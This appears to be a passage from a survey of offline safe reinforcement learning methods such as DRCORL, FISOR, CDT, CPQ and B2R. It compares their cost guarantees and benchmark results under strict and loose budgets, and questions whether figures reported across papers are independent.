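*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025; it later appeared as *Don't Trade Off Safety*) introduces DRCORL, which trains a diffusion model to imitate the data and then uses it to keep a simpler policy close to that data. The simpler policy is Gaussian and is trained to maximise estimated value minus a penalty on D(π_θ‖π_β). For reward alone, the ideal solution is again the behaviour policy times an exponential weight, but DRCORL reaches it by following gradients. The diffusion model supplies the gradient of the penalty during training and is not used when the policy runs.

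When the estimated cost is well below the budget, DRCORL follows the gradient g_r, which raises reward. When the cost is well above the budget, it follows g_c, which lowers cost. In a band around the budget, it combines the two. If they point in broadly the same direction, it averages them. Otherwise, it removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other before averaging. For example, if g_r = (1, 0) and g_c = (−1, 1), the adjusted gradients are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and their average is (0.25, 0.75). A small step in that direction raises reward and lowers cost.

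The method needs no cost multiplier, but the user has to choose the width of the band and the strength of the penalty. It also evaluates the policy's own actions, some of which may not be in the dataset. Guo and colleagues guard against underestimating cost by training several cost networks and using their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation. They also raise the cost values of the policy's actions, an approach that CPQ's designers rejected.

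The paper's cost guarantee is relative to the behaviour policy. The new policy's discounted cost exceeds that of the data by at most (c_max + γε)√(2d)/(1 − γ)², where d limits the divergence in both directions, c_max is the largest cost of a step and ε is a cost advantage. With d = 0.01, c_max = 1, ε = 0 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400, but the discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative for these values. Staying close to the recorded runs would also not help if those runs were unsafe. The paper's separate guarantee for finite state spaces leaves out the penalty that keeps the policy near the data.

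### The methods side by side

| Method | Where safety enters | Are unseen actions evaluated? | What the user tunes | Can the budget change after training? | What the theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAWAC | Cost term in the weight | No | Temperature, cost penalty | No, but only the policy needs retraining | Loose bound on the ideal policy's average cost |
| FISOR | Zero weight for unsafe actions in feasible states | Only when choosing among candidates at run time | Sharpness of the weights, feasibility settings | It has no budget and aims for zero violations | Safety if the values are exact and the data cover the states visited |
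| BCQ-Lag | Changing cost multiplier | Yes, close to recorded ones | Speed of the multiplier, size of the shifts | No | The limit holds at best once training converges |
| Conservative Q-learning | Nowhere | Yes, with lowered reward values | Strength of the penalty | It has no budget | Nothing about cost |
| CPQ | Unsafe and unfamiliar actions worth zero | Yes, with raised costs | Threshold for unfamiliar actions | No | Estimated cost within the limit |
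| CDT | Requested cost | No | Requested reward and cost | Yes | Loose bound on the gap between request and result |
| B2R | Removal of unsafe runs, cost label | No | Requested reward | Not in the main version | A probability of safety if predictions are accurate |
| DRCORL | Choice of gradient | Yes, with raised costs | Width of the band, penalty | No | Cost not too far above that of the data |

None of these guarantees is strong enough to certify a real policy. FAWAC and FISOR have a practical advantage because their value estimates do not depend on the policy, so an error in the policy cannot feed back into them. BCQ-Lag, CPQ and DRCORL learn some or all of their values together with their policy.

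The methods also differ in speed. Keswani and colleagues timed each one over 1,000 steps of a simulated walking robot, including the time taken to run the simulation. CPQ took less than a second and FOCAL took 1.43 seconds. FISOR took about 18 seconds because its diffusion model refines each action several times. At about 18 milliseconds per step, FISOR may still be fast enough for many machines, but not for a controller that must act every few milliseconds.

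### Results under strict budgets

Keswani and colleagues made the widest comparison, using a budget of 10 for SafetyGymnasium and 5 for the other simulators. The table gives the average normalised reward and cost, and the number of tasks within budget.

| Method | SafetyGymnasium, 9 tasks | BulletSafetyGym, 8 tasks | MetaDrive, 9 tasks | Within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 0.49 / 7.67 | 0.72 / 10.58 | 0.40 / 3.21 | 0 of 26 |
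| BCQ-Lag | 0.52 / 12.58 | 0.71 / 10.63 | 0.59 / 7.48 | 1 of 26 |
| CPQ | 0.05 / 11.51 | 0.32 / 5.28 | −0.06 / 0.24 | 12 of 26 |
| CDT | 0.61 / 3.65 | 0.63 / 2.09 | 0.25 / 1.45 | 10 of 26 |
| LSPC | 0.49 / 1.29 | 0.43 / 0.32 | 0.59 / 1.22 | 15 of 26 |
| FISOR | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.36 / 0.25 | 26 of 26 |
| FOCAL | 0.47 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.70 | 26 of 26 |

BCQ-Lag was no safer than plain cloning on average. CPQ's count of 12 is misleading because none of its safe policies earned a reward above zero. On CarButton1, CPQ's cost was 40 times the budget. CPQ has no separate term that keeps the policy near the data, so little else can stop the policy from drifting when its test for unfamiliar actions fails. Zheng and colleagues also suspect that the artificially raised costs distort CPQ's value estimates.

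FISOR and FOCAL both use the feasible value and check candidate actions at run time. The table is better evidence for these two features than for any way of training the policy. Weighting alone does not explain FISOR's success, because LSPC also uses exponential weights and exceeded the budget on 11 tasks. FOCAL was safe on all 26 tasks, and it moves actions along a gradient instead of weighting them.

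The averages also don't show that CDT did better than FISOR on some tasks. CDT was within budget on six tasks in SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym and earned more reward than FISOR on all six. On HopperVelocity, for example, CDT scored 0.64 and FISOR 0.14. BCQ-Lag's one safe policy, on Walker2dVelocity, earned a reward of 0.80 with no cost, while FISOR earned 0.57 at a cost of 0.97. However, FISOR earned more than CDT on the four driving tasks where CDT was safe.

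### How independent are the figures?

Several papers report similar figures for these methods, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because one paper almost certainly reuses another's numbers. Keswani and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues share 24 tasks, and on all of them their figures for plain cloning, CDT, BCQ-Lag, CPQ, COptiDICE and FISOR are identical to two decimals. New training runs would not produce such a match. The two papers' SafetyGymnasium averages differ only because Keswani and colleagues replaced two pushing tasks with two velocity tasks. With the earlier selection of tasks, CDT averages 0.50/4.31 and FISOR 0.30/0.35.

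Papers with looser budgets also report some of the same figures. The CDT results in FAWAC's comparison match those reported by Su and colleagues on all six tasks, except for one reward. Su and colleagues state that some of their figures come from DSRL's published implementation.

Results can change greatly when researchers retrain a rival method. Guo and colleagues ran CDT on four velocity tasks with a budget of 10. The table compares their results with those reported by Keswani and colleagues for the same tasks and budget.

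| Task | DRCORL | CDT, new runs | CDT, Keswani and colleagues | FISOR | LSPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.91 / 6.04 | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.89 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.69 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.86 / 0.00 | 0.48 / 3.65 | 0.97 / 0.55 | 0.89 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.31 |
| Hopper | 0.68 / 0.79 | 0.21 / 1.12 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.14 / 0.55 | 0.73 / 0.45 |
| Walker2d | 0.74 / 0.30 | 0.73 / 1.95 | 0.75 / 0.12 | 0.57 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.76 |

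CDT is unsafe on all four tasks in one set of figures and safe on all four in the other. Guo and colleagues used CDT's default settings without tuning, which may explain part of the difference. CPQ's results on Hopper vary even more, from 0.57/0.00 in their runs to 0.25/15.02 in the other set. DRCORL clearly beats CDT in its own paper, but with the other figures CDT is also safe and gets slightly more reward on average. LSPC gets more reward than DRCORL on every task. Comparisons across papers are rough, but differences between implementations can evidently be as large as differences between methods.

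Haroon and Fleming also retrained CDT and CPQ from scratch with budgets of 20 and 25. Both methods still exceeded the budget on most tasks, so the strict budgets of 5 and 10 are not the only reason for their poor safety.

### What looser budgets change

Much of the work on constrained methods uses the original DSRL budgets, which are 10, 20 and 40 for BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive. Averaging over these instead of using a budget of 5 divides the normalised cost by 3.4 even if the policy stays the same. On the driving tasks, BCQ-Lag's cost fell from 7.48 to 2.05, while an unchanged policy's cost would have fallen to 2.18, so BCQ-Lag's multiplier apparently had little effect on its average cost.

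CDT's cost on the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks fell from 2.09 under the strict budget to 1.04 under the larger budgets. The change of scale alone would have produced a bigger fall, so CDT used some of the extra budget. FAWAC's comparison leaves out the two Ant tasks and gives CDT a cost of 0.93. Without those tasks, CDT's cost under the strict budget is 1.24, so most of the fall from 2.09 to 0.93 comes from the choice of tasks.

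The next table shows results for these six tasks under the looser budgets. The TraC and B2R results come from Su and colleagues, and the rest come from Koirala and colleagues.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPQ | 0.49 | 1.49 | 2 of 6 |
| CDT | 0.69 | 0.93 | 4 of 6 |
| B2R | 0.63 | 0.33 | 6 of 6 |
| TraC | 0.62 | 0.42 | 6 of 6 |
| FAWAC-P | 0.59 | 0.17 | 6 of 6 |
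| FISOR | 0.41 | 0.04 | 6 of 6 |

FISOR could not use the larger budgets, which makes it look much too cautious here. Its rewards are the same as those reported by Zheng and colleagues, and its costs match theirs after rescaling. On DroneRun, for example, their normalised cost of 0.55 at a budget of 5 means a cost of 2.75 per episode. Dividing 2.75 by the budgets of 10, 20 and 40 and averaging the results gives 0.16, the figure in FAWAC's comparison.

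Constrained methods have the reverse problem when the cost limit is strict. They aim to use the full limit, so a small error puts them over it. Zheng and colleagues found that most of these methods are highly sensitive to the limit, and that in some cases lowering it led to a higher final cost. A limit of 5 therefore favours methods that aim for zero cost, while limits of up to 40 favour methods that can use the full limit.

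### Where sequence models do better

B2R has the strongest recent results under the looser budgets. It was safe on 35 of DSRL's 38 tasks and averaged 0.42/0.73 on SafetyGymnasium, 0.62/0.50 on BulletSafetyGym and 0.72/0.62 on MetaDrive, compared with 0.34/0.75, 0.52/0.82 and 0.18/0.58 for safe cloning. Both methods learn from the same runs, so the gain must come from B2R's extra inputs and more powerful model. The difference is very large on MetaDrive, perhaps because a driver's recent actions carry information that a single state does not. B2R also earned more reward than CORSDICE in every simulator, though the two papers may not have used the same budgets.

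B2R's three failures were on CarCircle1, CarCircle2 and AntCircle. Su and colleagues attribute these to the data, in which high reward usually comes with high cost and few runs stay inside a narrow safe area. The AntCircle data did support a safe policy, however, because FISOR had no cost there under a much stricter budget, though its reward was only 0.20 against B2R's 0.45. Su and colleagues also report that B2R balances reward and safety better than FISOR under FISOR's own strict budgets.

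*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026) instead adjusts a trained CDT while it runs, without changing its parameters. FISOR had consistently lower cost than the adjusted CDT but earned less reward. The paper treats the two approaches as complementary, since FISOR makes a policy safe during training and self-alignment corrects an existing policy.

### When each approach suits

FISOR is the best fit when a single violation would be serious and the data contain examples of violations, because it aims for zero cost and has the best results under strict budgets. When some cost is acceptable, as with wear on a machine, FISOR is a poor choice because it leaves the allowed cost unused, and B2R and FAWAC are better candidates. B2R needs enough complete runs within budget, while FAWAC can also learn from the good steps of runs that exceeded it.

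CDT suits a system whose budget will change after training, provided the data contain many runs near each budget the user might request. It is risky when safe runs are scarce, as in the tempting datasets, where FAWAC-T did far better.

Gradient methods such as DRCORL and FOCAL make sense when the recorded actions are mediocre and better ones lie close by, because weighting can only favour actions that are in the data. But gradient methods need value estimates that remain accurate slightly outside the data, which is more plausible for a smoothly moving robot than for a car centimetres from a wall.

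BCQ-Lag and CPQ are hard to recommend for purely offline use. A changing multiplier is more useful when a simulator or a supervised trial can measure the policy's true cost, because it can be adjusted for real violations instead of estimated ones. Conservative Q-learning can provide cautious reward values within a larger method, as it did in the sepsis study.
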